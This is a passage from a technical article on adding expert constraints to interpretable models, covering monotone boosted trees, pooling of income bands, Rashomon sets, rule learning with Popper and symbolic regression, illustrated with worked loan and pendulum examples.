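Here s_i is the total score of case i, and y_i is +1 if the outcome happened and −1 if it didn't. The first term is small when high scores go with cases where the outcome happened. The second adds a penalty of C₀ for every input used. The experts' statements go into 𝓛, the set of permitted points. For example, 𝓛 might allow whole numbers from −5 to 5 for most inputs but only 0 to 5 for a missed payment. It can also include logical rules, such as using at most three age thresholds or predicting a risk of at least 90% for a certain kind of patient.

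While it runs, the algorithm tracks the best score found so far and a bound that no permitted score can beat. When the two meet, the score is provably the best one on the training data. If that score performs badly, the experts know that their constraints are too strict or the data too weak, and that a better algorithm wouldn't help. Solving the problem with and without a constraint shows exactly how much the constraint worsens the best result on the training data. The proof can take a long time. On an artificial dataset with 50,000 cases and 20 inputs, RiskSLIM found a good score in 9 minutes and the best one after almost four hours. With a limit of five inputs and 20 minutes, it had the best AUC on five of six real datasets in a comparison with six methods based on rounding.

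Newer methods change what the algorithm optimises or counts. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) limits the number of questions instead of the number of thresholds, which makes sense because three age thresholds need only one question. Its method beat the baselines on three of four datasets. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) trains the score to make the resulting decisions more useful, and its tests include a large credit dataset. But many widely used clinical scores still come from expert consensus, according to *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026). In those cases, experts choose the points as well as the constraints, and nobody learns how much accuracy is lost as a result.

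### Curves that may only fall

A monotonicity constraint on income requires that predicted risk never rise as income rises. This is simple to enforce in an EBM because each small tree uses one input. The algorithm keeps only income trees whose output falls or stays level as income rises, so their sum can't rise either. InterpretML, the software for EBMs, has a setting for this.

Boosted trees need more care because each tree combines inputs. The algorithm can reject any question about income that would give the higher-income side the higher risk. But a later question about debt on that side could still give one of its leaves a higher risk than a leaf on the lower-income side. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) explains that XGBoost and LightGBM therefore also put bounds on the leaf values. This guarantees that raising one applicant's income, with everything else fixed, never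 raises their predicted risk. The model remains opaque, but experts can rely on this one property.

Experts can also say which inputs may interact. *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost* (2023) limits which inputs may share a tree and then rearranges the trees into curves and two-way tables, so a normally opaque method produces an additive model. If risk must fall as income rises, that constraint has to apply to the sum of the curve and the tables, because a table can reverse the curve's effect. Suppose the income curve falls by 0.2 from one band to the next, but the table for income and missed payments rises by 0.3 for people who have missed a payment. Their risk then rises with income.

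Koklev measured the cost of monotonicity constraints on five public credit datasets, comparing constrained and unconstrained boosted trees on the same data. Koklev also trained models with every constraint deliberately reversed, so that, for example, risk could never fall as debt rose less. The XGBoost results were:

| Dataset | Training cases | Inputs constrained | Loss of AUC | Loss of AUC, constraints reversed |
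|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Polish companies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.3% | about 4% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 1.1% | 2.5% |

These are relative losses, so 0.8% would turn an AUC of 0.780 into 0.774. Sensible constraints caused almost no loss on the large datasets. The loss was largest for the Polish companies, where Koklev constrained nearly two thirds of the inputs on a fairly small dataset. The predicted probabilities worsened even more there, with the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome) getting about 13% worse. A lender that sets prices or limits from the probabilities should check them as well as the AUC.

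### Pooling the income bands

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm imposes a monotonicity constraint on a curve. It goes through the bands in order, and whenever two neighbours violate the constraint, it replaces both values with their average, weighted by the number of applicants in each band. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) applies it to the finished curves of an EBM and notes that the result is the closest curve in squared distance that satisfies the constraint. A model trained under the constraint would not give exactly the same numbers, because its other curves could adjust too.

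Suppose the loan model's five income bands hold 300, 400, 250, 50 and 200 applicants. The bands contribute +0.6, +0.2, −0.5, −0.1 and −0.4 to the log-odds.

1. The first three contributions fall, so the algorithm leaves them alone.
2. The fourth, −0.1, is above the third, −0.5. Their weighted average is (250 × −0.5 + 50 × −0.1) / 300 = −0.433.
3. The fifth, −0.4, is above −0.433, so it joins the pool: (300 × −0.433 + 200 × −0.4) / 500 = −0.42.
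4. The second band, at +0.2, is still above the pool, so the algorithm stops.

| Income band | Applicants | Contribution before | Contribution after | Risk with a missed payment, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| 2 | 400 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 250 | −0.5 | −0.42 | 35.4% | 37.3% |
| 4 | 50 | −0.1 | −0.42 | 45.0% | 37.3% |
| 5 | 200 | −0.4 | −0.42 | 37.8% | 37.3% |

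The refused applicant in the fourth band now has a predicted risk of 37%, below the limit of 40%, and gets the loan. No other decision changes, but the predicted risk for people in the third band rises slightly, which is a side effect if the expert's complaint was only about the fourth band.

The algorithm cannot identify which band is wrong, and it gives larger bands more weight. If the fourth band held 500 applicants instead of 50, the algorithm would pool it with the third at −0.23 and leave the fifth unchanged. Applicants in the third or fourth band with a missed payment would then have a risk of 41.7%. The constraint would hold, but the lender would refuse more people than before.

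### A penalty for leaving the expert's curve

Sometimes an expert has a whole curve in mind but isn't sure of every value. The algorithm can then minimise

$$L(\omega) + \lambda \sum_k (\omega_k - e_k)^2$$

where L is the usual loss, ω_k is the model's contribution for band k, and e_k is the expert's. (This λ is a single number, unlike the points in RiskSLIM.) With λ = 0 the expert has no influence, and with a huge λ the model copies the expert's curve.

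A simplified loss shows what intermediate values of λ do. If the loss in each band is the number of applicants, n_k, times the squared distance from the value d_k that the data alone would give, the best contribution is (n_k d_k + λe_k) / (n_k + λ). The expert's opinion then counts like λ extra applicants in every band. If the expert draws −0.5 for the fourth band and λ = 100, the band's contribution moves two thirds of the way there, to −0.37, and the applicant with a missed payment gets the loan at a risk of 38.5%. A band with 400 applicants would move only a fifth of the way, which seems right, since experts are most useful where data are scarce. But with λ = 50 the applicant's risk is 40.1%, and the lender refuses. Because λ can change the decision, the lender should choose it by testing on cases held out of training, and record the reason for the choice. The penalty also doesn't guarantee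 a falling curve, so if the curve must fall, the model needs a constraint.

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, turn the problem round. Instead of choosing λ, the expert draws a curve, and the method finds the closest model in a Rashomon set, with a margin such as 1% of the best model's loss. Near the best model the loss curves upwards like a bowl, so the set is roughly an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension for each band of each input. It is long in the directions where changes cost little, such as the contribution of a band with few people. Zhong and colleagues fit an ellipsoid with centre ω_c and shape Q, and then solve

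$$\min_{\omega} \lVert \omega - \omega_{\text{req}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (\omega - \omega_c)^T Q\, (\omega - \omega_c) \le 1$$

where ω_req is the model the expert asked for. In a diabetes dataset, their model's curve for blood pressure had a jump at about 60. They tried two requests to remove it, one raising the part to the left of the jump and the other levelling both sides. Both requested models fell outside the ellipsoid, and the closest ones inside kept a small jump. The expert learns from this that removing the jump in that way would cost more accuracy than the margin allows. Asking only for a curve that never rises did give an acceptable model. Each answer took less than a twentieth of a second, although fitting the ellipsoid beforehand took 5 to 18 minutes on three datasets.

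### Letting experts choose among near-equal models

All these methods need experts to say what they want. Zhong and colleagues point out that experts often can't do this until they see a model they dislike, and then have to wait for another one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) calls this the interaction bottleneck and proposes computing many good models at once, so that experts can look through them.

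The difficulty with decision trees is the number of candidates. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) introduced TreeFARMS, which finds every near-optimal tree but often runs out of memory. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists the trees from best to worst, so a user can stop early. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much faster method that isn't guaranteed to find every one.

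PRAXIS scores a tree by its errors plus a penalty for each leaf, so lower is better. Take 1,000 past loans and a penalty of 10 per leaf:

1. A fast method builds one good tree, which scores 200. With a margin of 3%, the budget for every other tree is 206.
2. PRAXIS tries each possible first question. For "Missed payment?", the fast method estimates a cost of 92 for the applicants who answer no and 110 for those who answer yes. The total is 202, so the question stays. For "Over 40?" the total is 213, and PRAXIS discards all trees that start with it.
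3. On the "no" side of "Missed payment?", PRAXIS looks for all subtrees that cost at most 206 − 110 = 96, and treats each further question in the same way.
4. If the best of these costs 91, the "yes" side may cost up to 206 − 91 = 115. If the search there finds a subtree cheaper than 110, the budget for the "no" side grows, and PRAXIS repeats the search until neither side improves.

Every tree it returns is within the budget, but it can miss others that qualify when the fast method overestimates how much of the budget a branch uses. In tests on 22 datasets with known answers, it found more than 98% of the trees on average for each dataset. On one with 30,000 credit customers and 225 yes-or-no inputs, it took 26 seconds, while SORTeD took 18 hours and TreeFARMS didn't finish.

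Thousands of trees are too many to read one by one, so *TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that arranges them in rings by their decision rules and lets users filter them. For predicting re-arrest within two years, it shows 1,365 trees of about equal accuracy. All of them use prior offences, and 33 use neither age nor sex. A court that didn't want to use those two inputs could choose among the 33 with almost no loss of accuracy, although the remaining inputs might still act as proxies. The paper illustrates the tool with invented users and doesn't test it on real ones. For point scores, *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) presents a way to search the near-optimal set, without listing every model, for the one that treats two groups most equally or uses the fewest inputs.

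Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, tested model selection with human participants. They trained 92 EBMs of similar accuracy to predict demand for rental bikes, varying the inputs, the number of pair terms, the detail of the curves and which curves had to be monotone. The 108 participants, all with management experience, rated how helpful various models were. An algorithm then used the ratings to pick a final model for 53 of them, while the other 55 got one at random. All participants used their final model to write five insights for the company.

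The 53 participants ended up with 44 different models. Rosenberger and colleagues take this as a sign that people have distinct needs, but it is weak evidence, because handing out 92 models at random to 53 people would give about 40 different ones. The chosen models also didn't help with the task, as insights from them averaged 1.82 out of 6, compared with 1.88 for the random models. The participants weren't experts on bike rental, and nobody asked them to find a fault. We don't yet know whether loan officers or doctors would pick a safer model from such a set.

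### Checking the expert

An expert's rule may be false. Koklev's protocol for justifying a constraint requires an economic reason, support in earlier research and evidence drawn only from the training data. If the evidence is mixed, the input is left unconstrained. The protocol also includes a check that the numbers run in the expected direction, since a file might code the best payment record as 1 or as 9.

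The analyst should first check whether the unconstrained curve breaks the expert's rule and, if it does, whether chance could explain it. In the loan model, the fourth band is 0.4 above the third, but it has only 50 applicants, so the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.35. The gap could easily be chance, and the analyst should give the expert the benefit of the doubt. With ten times as many applicants in every band, the same gap would be more than three standard errors, and the expert should explain why the data are wrong.

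A Rashomon set, the set of near-optimal models for a dataset, can answer the same question without a formula. Zhong and colleagues found a deep dip in one curve of a model for intensive-care patients, so they sampled 10,000 models from its Rashomon set. About 70% had the dip, but some of the others jumped upwards at the same place. Only about one patient in 8,000 fell in that range, which was too little data to show which shape was right, so an expert could choose between them.

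Reversing the constraint is another useful test. If the reversed version is much worse, as with Give Me Some Credit, the data clearly support the expert's direction. For the Polish companies, the reversed constraints hurt performance less than twice as much as the sensible ones, which suggests that some of the 41 rules were wrong or unnecessary. None of these tests is decisive when the records are misleading. A rule that asthma never lowers the risk of death would have failed them on the pneumonia data, but it was still the right rule for deciding whom to admit.

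Other rules hold for only part of a variable's range. Koklev advises leaving age unconstrained because its effect is often U-shaped. Suppose there are equal numbers of young, middle-aged and older applicants, and age contributes +0.5, −0.3 and +0.4 to their respective scores. If an expert insists that risk rises with age, pooling gives the first two groups +0.1 each. With the loan model's intercept and no missed payment, the predicted risk of young applicants falls from 37.8% to 28.9%, and that of middle-aged applicants rises from 21.4% to 28.9%. The two groups' average predicted risk hardly changes, so a check on all applicants together would probably miss the mistake. Comparing predicted and actual defaults within each age group would reveal it.

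The hardest failure to see is a constraint that moves the fault to another input. In the GitHub discussion *Monotone models*, the developers of EBMs wrote that models constrained during boosting tend to bypass the constraint through correlated inputs. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) helps explain why. When several inputs carry nearly the same information, tiny numerical differences determine which one a boosted tree uses, and the choice barely affects its predictions. If the income curve may not rise in the fourth band, the model can assign extra risk to a type of job that is common there. The income curve then looks correct, but people in other bands with that type of job also get the extra risk.

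To catch this, the analyst trains the model with and without the constraint and compares the average predicted risk in each subgroup. Suppose the unconstrained model gives the fourth band an average risk of 28%. If the constrained model gives 22%, the constraint has lowered the predicted risk for the intended group. If it gives 27%, another input is probably offsetting the constraint, usually one whose curve changed most between the two fits. Comparing the averages by type of job also shows who else is affected. The analyst can then constrain the second input as well, remove it, or, as the developers suggest, apply pooling after training, when the other curves can no longer adjust.

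Outcomes in new data help to decide which of the two fits to believe. If the unconstrained model predicts defaults better in a large subgroup, the expert should reconsider the rule. In a subgroup of 50 people, the outcomes will rarely show which model is better, and the lender may have no outcomes to compare if it used to refuse most of those people.

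## Building expert knowledge into learned rules and formulas

Point scores, curves and trees describe each applicant by the columns of a table, so constraints on these models can only refer to those columns. Some expert knowledge doesn't fit this format. A loan officer may know that it matters who guarantees a loan, and a physicist knows that adding metres to seconds makes no sense. Inductive logic programming can use the loan officer's knowledge, because it learns rules about people or things and the relations between them. Symbolic regression, which learns formulas, can use the physicist's knowledge.

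### Rules from facts and examples

*XAI-LAW* (2026), which presents a tool for legal decisions, describes the goal of inductive logic programming as finding rules that explain a set of examples, given background knowledge. Experts supply the background knowledge as facts and predicates, which are properties or relations such as "A has missed a payment" or "B guarantees A's loan". They also choose the form of the rules, including which predicates may appear as conditions, and provide positive and negative examples.

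Here the positive examples are two applicants who defaulted, and the negative examples are three who repaid:

| Applicant | Missed a payment | Self-employed | Guarantor | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | no | yes | Finn | yes |
| Ben | yes | yes | Gita | no |
| Cleo | no | no | Hugo | yes |
| Dev | yes | no | none | no |
| Eva | no | yes | Gita | no |

At first the expert permits only the predicates for missed payments and self-employment, with one or two conditions per rule and no use of "not". Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, introduced a learner called Popper that proposes a rule set, tests it, and uses each failure to rule out others. On this table, the method works as follows:

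1. The learner proposes "A defaults if A has missed a payment". The rule covers Ben and Dev, who repaid, and neither of the defaulters. Extra conditions can only make a rule cover fewer people, so every stricter version will miss the defaulters too. Extra rules can only cover more people, so every rule set that contains this rule will still be wrong about Ben and Dev. The learner discards all of them.
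2. It proposes "A defaults if A is self-employed". This misses Cleo and wrongly covers Ben and Eva, so the learner again discards the stricter versions and the larger rule sets.
3. No candidates remain, and the learner stops without an answer. Allowing "not" wouldn't help, because Ana and Eva have the same entries in both columns and only Ana defaulted.

The expert now adds one predicate, "B guarantees A's loan". The bank's records also show that Finn and Hugo have missed payments and Gita hasn't.

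4. The learner proposes "A defaults if someone guarantees A's loan". This covers both defaulters, but also Ben and Eva. The rule is too general, so the learner keeps its stricter versions.
5. It proposes "A defaults if B guarantees A's loan and B has missed a payment". This covers Ana and Cleo and nobody else.

The learner never tests "someone guarantees A's loan and A has missed a payment", because step 1 already eliminated it. This kind of pruning makes large searches possible. Two of Cropper and Morel's experiments had about 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ possible rules, and Popper doesn't need to list them in advance. If any rule set fits all the examples, Popper is guaranteed to find the shortest one. *Learning Logic Programs by Explaining Failures* (2021) extends the method by finding which part of a failed rule caused the failure, so the learner can discard every rule that contains that part.

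An analyst could get the same result by adding a column for whether the guarantor has missed a payment and then training an ordinary decision tree, but would have to think of that combination first. In inductive logic programming, the expert only has to name the relation, and the learner looks for useful combinations. Five applicants are far too few to trust the result, and the expert should judge whether the rule makes sense.

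The expert can do this because the rules stay explicit throughout. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1994 method that encoded expert rules in a neural network and refined them by training, after which nobody could read the rules back out.

### Wrong records and one-sided examples

The first version of Popper can't handle errors in the data. Suppose a clerk records by mistake that Eva defaulted. Every fact about Eva that a rule can use is also true of Ben, so every rule that covers Eva also covers Ben, and no rule set fits all five records.

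Later systems accept some errors. A common approach is to minimise

$$\text{length of the rules} + \text{false positives} + \text{false negatives}$$

where the length counts the conclusion and each condition. The guarantor rule has length 3 and makes no errors on the original table, so it costs 3. Predicting that nobody defaults has length 0 and makes two errors, so it costs 2 and wins. With 50 applicants in the same proportions, the guarantor rule still costs 3, while "nobody defaults" costs 20. If clerks then record five of the 30 repayers as defaulters, the costs are 8 and 25. The guarantor rule survives the errors because it now has enough evidence behind it.

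This measure fails when all the examples are of one kind. If a file contains only defaulters, the rule "everyone defaults" has length 1 and no errors. Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, instead count the bits needed to state the rules and then the examples. Part of this message identifies which of the people covered by a rule are in the file. If the file contains 10 defaulters and "everyone defaults" covers 1,000 customers, that part takes log₂ C(1000, 10), or 78 bits. For a narrower rule that covers only 20 customers, including all 10 defaulters, it takes 17.5 bits. The narrower rule therefore gives a shorter total message unless it takes about 60 more bits to state.

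Sharma and colleagues compared the two cost functions on 30 datasets, including logic puzzles and artificial tasks, and on noisy real data about drugs for Alzheimer's disease. They found no significant difference on the standard tasks, on the drug data, or after randomising the labels of 10% to 50% of the training examples. But the new cost function was 9.2 percentage points more accurate with only positive examples and 25.9 points more accurate with only negative ones. It was also more accurate at all eight training sizes from 1 to 500 examples, with the largest gain, 6.8 points, for a single example.

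This is good evidence for the new cost function, because both cost functions were used to choose among rules from the same kind of search. But the study didn't include decision trees or boosted trees as baselines, so lenders can't tell from it whether inductive logic programming would predict defaults better than the models they already have.

### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression represents each formula as a tree. In the tree for c × √(L/g), a multiplication at the top joins the constant c to a square root, and below the square root a division joins L and g, which makes six nodes in all. The traditional search, called genetic programming, starts with random trees. It makes small changes, such as replacing a plus with a times, and swaps branches between trees. The program fits the constants in each new formula to the data and keeps the formulas with the best scores. A typical score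 to minimise is

$$\text{average squared error} + \lambda \cdot \text{number of nodes}$$

The error is the difference between the formula's output and the measured value, and λ sets how much the first term must fall to justify adding another node.

A formula can have a low error on the measured data and still be wrong. For example, the period T of a pendulum is the time it takes to swing out and back. If all the measured pendulums are between 0.9 and 1.1 metres long, the formula T = 1.003 × (1 + L), where L is the length in metres, is within 0.2% of the true period. But for a pendulum 4 metres long, it gives 5.0 seconds instead of 4.0. *L2G-SR* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the similar example of x − x³/6, which is almost equal to sin x near zero but has a different structure.

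### What physics settles before the data

Units rule out the bad formula immediately, because nobody can add a length in metres to the plain number 1. They also do much more. Suppose the period might depend on the length L, the strength of gravity g and the mass m, and try T = c × Lᵃ × gᵇ × mᵈ, where c has no unit. Both sides must be in seconds:

$$\text{s} = \text{m}^a \cdot (\text{m}/\text{s}^2)^b \cdot \text{kg}^d = \text{m}^{a+b} \cdot \text{s}^{-2b} \cdot \text{kg}^d$$

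1. There are no kilograms on the left, so d = 0, and the mass doesn't matter.
2. The seconds must match, so −2b = 1, and b = −1/2.
3. The metres must cancel, so a + b = 0, and a = 1/2.

Therefore T = c√(L/g), and only c has to be estimated from data. A measured period of 2.01 seconds for a 1-metre pendulum gives c = 2.01/√(1/9.81) = 6.30, close to the theoretical value of 2π, or 6.28.

Units can also reveal a missing input. If all the measurements come from one place, g never changes, and the search may return T = 2.006√L. This fits perfectly, but its constant must have units of seconds per square root of a metre, which suggests that it includes a physical quantity. On the Moon, the formula would be wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

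But the angle from which the pendulum starts has no unit, so c could be any function of the angle θ. Experts can narrow this down in other ways:

- **Permitted operators.** A search without square roots can't express the right formula at all, only approximate it.
- **Known limits.** For very small swings, c must settle to a constant.
- **Shape constraints.** Starting on the left or the right makes no difference, so c depends only on the size of the angle. It also never falls as the swing gets wider, which is a monotonicity constraint like the one on the income curve.

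The simplest remaining candidate is c = c₀ + c₁θ², with c₁ at least 0. An expert who insisted that the starting angle doesn't matter would be nearly right at 20 degrees, where the period is 0.8% longer than for a tiny swing, but wrong at 90 degrees, where it is 18% longer. Marra and colleagues warn that such false or overly strict constraints can worsen a model.

Axioms are the most demanding form of knowledge. Experts write down a background theory, and a theorem prover checks whether a formula follows from it. For the pendulum, the theory is Newton's second law and the force that pulls the weight back towards the middle. The formula T = 2π√(L/g) follows from this theory for small swings. The fitted formula, with 6.30 in place of 2π, does not, but a prover can show that it is within 0.3% of one that does. In 2023 Cornelio and colleagues built AI-Descartes, which combines symbolic regression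 with a theorem prover. They tested it on Kepler's third law, relativistic time dilation and a law about gases sticking to surfaces. A few data points could be enough when the prover chose among formulas with similar errors. All three laws were already known, so the tests don't show how well the method works with an incomplete theory.

Lending has no axioms of this kind, but units still matter. A decision shouldn't change because someone enters the amounts in cents instead of euros. The ratio of debt to income is the same in either unit. A rule that refuses anyone with debts above €20,000 gives the same decisions only if someone also converts the limit, and inflation slowly lowers the limit's real value.

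### How much the permitted operators matter

*Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (Yao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple form of symbolic regression on 129 invented equations about chemical reactions, populations, oscillations and materials. The program starts with the plain variables and adds up to five terms, one at a time, each time choosing the term that reduces the error most and refitting all the constants. The terms come from a fixed list built from powers, products, sines, cosines, exponentials, logarithms and square roots, and the program uses no information about what the variables mean.

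The program solved 77.7% of the equations, where an equation counts as solved if more than 95% of the predictions on new data are within 1% of the true value. Published results on the same equations were 29.5% for PySR, a genetic programming system, and 63.6% for SR-Scientist, which uses a language model. The systems had different amounts of computing time, so these results don't fairly compare the search methods. Yao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison within their study. When they allowed only powers and products, the program solved 27.5%, so the choice of operators made a difference of about 50 percentage points.

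Far fewer of the formulas, only 39.5%, remained very accurate both on new data from the same range and on data outside it. Only 19.8% had the same structure as the true equation, according to a language model that had to give the same verdict ten times. This strict rule probably understates the true share. Still, an expert who interprets or edits one of these formulas will often be working with the wrong terms, even if its predictions are accurate.

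### Language models as a source of candidates

A search can use a language model to generate candidates instead of starting from random trees or a fixed list. The language model takes the variable names and a description of the problem as input and suggests rules, new features, formulas or program code. An ordinary program scores each suggestion on data, and the language model revises it. The resulting model can still be interpretable because the language model takes no part in its decisions.

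Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, do this for medical decisions:

1. A program calculates statistics from the training data.
2. The language model lists what it knows about each variable, such as the thresholds doctors use.
3. From both, it writes a short Python program that classifies patients, with a comment on every branch.
4. The program runs on the training cases. The language model sees some of the cases it got wrong and some that the latest edit broke, and makes another small edit.
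5. After the last round, the system picks the version that did best on separate cases.

The method tracks the cases that each edit broke, which ordinary retraining usually ignores. In one run, the first version correctly identified about 95% of the positive cases but only 15% of the negative ones. After nine revisions, the balance between the two rates was much better.

Xu and colleagues report that the method did best with very little data. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. With ten training cases, the method scored 0.623 for predicting depression and 0.685 for a critical care task. CORELS, an algorithm that finds provably optimal rule lists, scored 0.411 and 0.520. Half the test cases were positive, so a rule that flags everyone scores 0.667, which is higher than the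 method's depression score and only slightly below its critical care score. In a comparison of seven language models with 1,000 training cases, the program from GPT-5.5 had the best F1 on the depression task, 0.664. It caught 89.9% of the positive cases but also flagged 80.8% of the negative ones, and its accuracy was about 55%.

When one class was 50 times as common as the other in the critical care training data, this was the only method that still recognised more than 40% of both classes. But Xu and colleagues didn't let any method give extra weight to the rare class, a standard remedy that might have helped the baselines do the same. With plenty of balanced data, several baselines did better than the rules.

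For formulas, progress has been fast. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, introduced 239 problems for testing such systems, and the best one they tried found the right structure for 31.5% of the equations in its best category. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) still reports single-digit percentages for this measure in its own comparison. Numerical accuracy has improved much more. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues reported these results for their system L2G-SR with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B:

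| Equations | LLM-SR, an earlier system | L2G-SR |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | 60.0% | 100.0% |
| Physics | 6.8% | 89.4% |
| Chemistry | 16.7% | 85.1% |
| Biology | 12.5% | 68.1% |

An equation counts as solved if all predictions are within 1% after dropping the worst 5%, which is almost the same measure Yao and colleagues used. L2G-SR gives the language model the physical units and uses a separate neural network, trained on artificial formulas, to estimate from the data how far a candidate's structure is from the right one. Without that network's estimates, the physics result fell from 89.4% to 74.2%. Averaged over all the equations in the table, L2G-SR solves about 86%. Yao and colleagues' fixed list, with no language model, solved 77.7% of the same set, so most of the apparent improvement over earlier systems doesn't require a language model's knowledge.

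### Knowledge or memory

A language model may suggest a good formula by applying knowledge of the subject or by recalling the formula from its training data. Shojaee and colleagues found signs of recall on 100 well-known physics equations, where the error dropped suddenly within the first few attempts instead of gradually, as it would in a real search. Their benchmark therefore uses invented equations and familiar ones rearranged to solve for a different variable. Even so, GPT-4o-mini produced the right structure for 7.2% of the rearranged equations without being given any data. *A-SR* (2026) notes that such equations can keep recognisable pieces of the originals.

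Yao and colleagues tried to measure what the language model contributes. They gave the same search different lists of terms, and sometimes replaced the variables' names with symbols such as x₁ and removed the description of the problem:

| Terms available to the search | Equations solved |
|---|---|
| Full fixed list | 77.7% |
| Full list and the language model's terms | 77.3% |
| The language model's terms only | 49.8% |
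| The same, with names hidden | 41.1% |
| Powers and products only | 27.5% |
| Powers and products, and the language model's terms | 58.1% |
| The same, with names hidden | 49.8% |

The language model did not improve results with the full list. With the list of powers and products, it added 31 points, 22 of which remained when the variable names were hidden. Those 22 points came from general mathematics, such as suggesting an exponential, which the full list already included. The other 8 came from knowing what the variables meant. Since the equations were invented, this is probably real knowledge, but an analyst who permits the right operators does not need it.

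Memorization is a bigger problem with public tables. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 all the rows of a dataset except those of one class, then asked it to label the missing rows. A model that learns only from the rows it sees can't get these right, because their label never appears in those rows. Eight standard methods scored zero. Claude recovered the labels almost perfectly for two famous datasets, on breast cancer and iris flowers, and largely recovered them for two others. The same model might suggest excellent rules for breast cancer data only because it remembers the data.

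Credit data have this problem too. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) examined five papers on language models for tables and found that none checked whether the models had been trained on the public test datasets, which included German Credit. Asking a model to reproduce rows isn't a sufficient check. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025), models could reproduce almost nothing from two well-known datasets, although another test indicated that they had been trained on them.

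The medical study by Xu and colleagues is more reassuring on this point because it used one private dataset and one with restricted access, and they state that the language models hadn't trained on either. Adding medical knowledge to the statistics made the results vary less between small samples, so the knowledge seems to have helped here, although the resulting rules were weak.

A lender can run a similar test on its own unpublished records, where a language model can't have memorized the outcomes. The test would compare three searches: one with the real column names, one with the names hidden, and one that uses a fixed list of candidates and no language model. If the real names improve the results, the language model is contributing knowledge about lending. If the fixed list works just as well, the lender can leave the language model out.

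### Search cost, missing predicates and long rule sets

Finding the best formula is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Practical systems therefore take shortcuts. With 60 candidate terms there are about 5.5 million ways to choose five, but adding one term at a time takes at most 290 trials. However, an early choice can lead the search away from the best formula. When given more terms, Yao and colleagues' program sometimes failed on an equation it had solved with fewer. For rules, Sharma and colleagues stopped each search with their new cost after 1,000 seconds, and the method isn't guaranteed to find the best rule set.

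More computing time doesn't help if the right predicate is missing. Popper can't invent new predicates, so without "B guarantees A's loan" it would never have found the rule about guarantors. Sometimes the learner finds a clumsy substitute. Suppose it can refer to guarantors by name but has no record of their missed payments. It can then learn "A defaults if Finn guarantees A's loan" and "A defaults if Hugo guarantees A's loan". A bank with 500 unreliable guarantors would need 500 such rules, and none would apply to a new guarantor.

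A rule set that is too long to read may therefore mean that a predicate is missing. The analyst can limit the length, raise the limit step by step, and measure the error each time. If the error falls only when the analyst allows many rules that each cover a handful of people, the analyst should show those people's records to an expert and ask what they have in common. An expert who notices that all of these people's guarantors have missed payments can supply the predicate that replaces 500 rules with one. If the expert finds nothing, the pattern may be complicated, or the rules may be fitting noise. Testing the rules on new applicants will show which is more likely.

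## Finding and editing a fault in an interpretable model

Constraints prevent only the faults that someone thinks of before training. The rest end up in the finished model, where someone has to find them by reading it. For an additive model, the work goes in this order:

1. Read each curve and pair table next to the number of cases behind every part of it.
2. List the shapes that surprise an expert.
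3. Find out what caused each one.
4. Choose the smallest edit that removes the fault.
5. Recalibrate, which means adjusting the intercept if the edit has shifted the average prediction for no good reason.
6. Test the edited model on the cases the edit affects and, separately, on all the others.
7. Record who changed what, and why.

Finding the cause of a fault and testing the edit are the hardest parts, because the data that produced the fault are often the only data available for checking either.

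### Reading the curves

Readers need to know how many cases a curve is based on to judge it. Caruana and colleagues recommend showing a histogram of the data with every curve, along with the input's normal range. They also trained their pneumonia model 100 times on random resamples of the patients and showed the spread of the results as error bars. The curve for age has a small jump at 67, where the bars are fairly narrow, so the jump may well be real. Above 100 the predicted risk drops, but the data include very few patients that old, and the bars are wide enough that the true risk may be level.

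Curves made of steps, like an EBM's, are better for this purpose than smooth ones. *FAST* (2024), a paper on fitting step-shaped curves, gives the example of daily car accidents in New York City over 12 years. The number changed abruptly in early 2020 because of the pandemic. The step-shaped curve jumps at that point, while a smooth curve fitted to the same data changes gradually, so a reader could easily miss the abrupt change.

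In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) had a team read the whole of a model that predicts which patients will return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. The data cover 15,589 stays at a German hospital. There were 1,423 possible inputs, so the researchers limited the model to 80 curves and 20 pair tables to keep the reading manageable. Two senior physicians and the model's developer agreed on what would count as a problem, then discussed every curve and table, wrote down its problems and removed any curve or table they couldn't justify.

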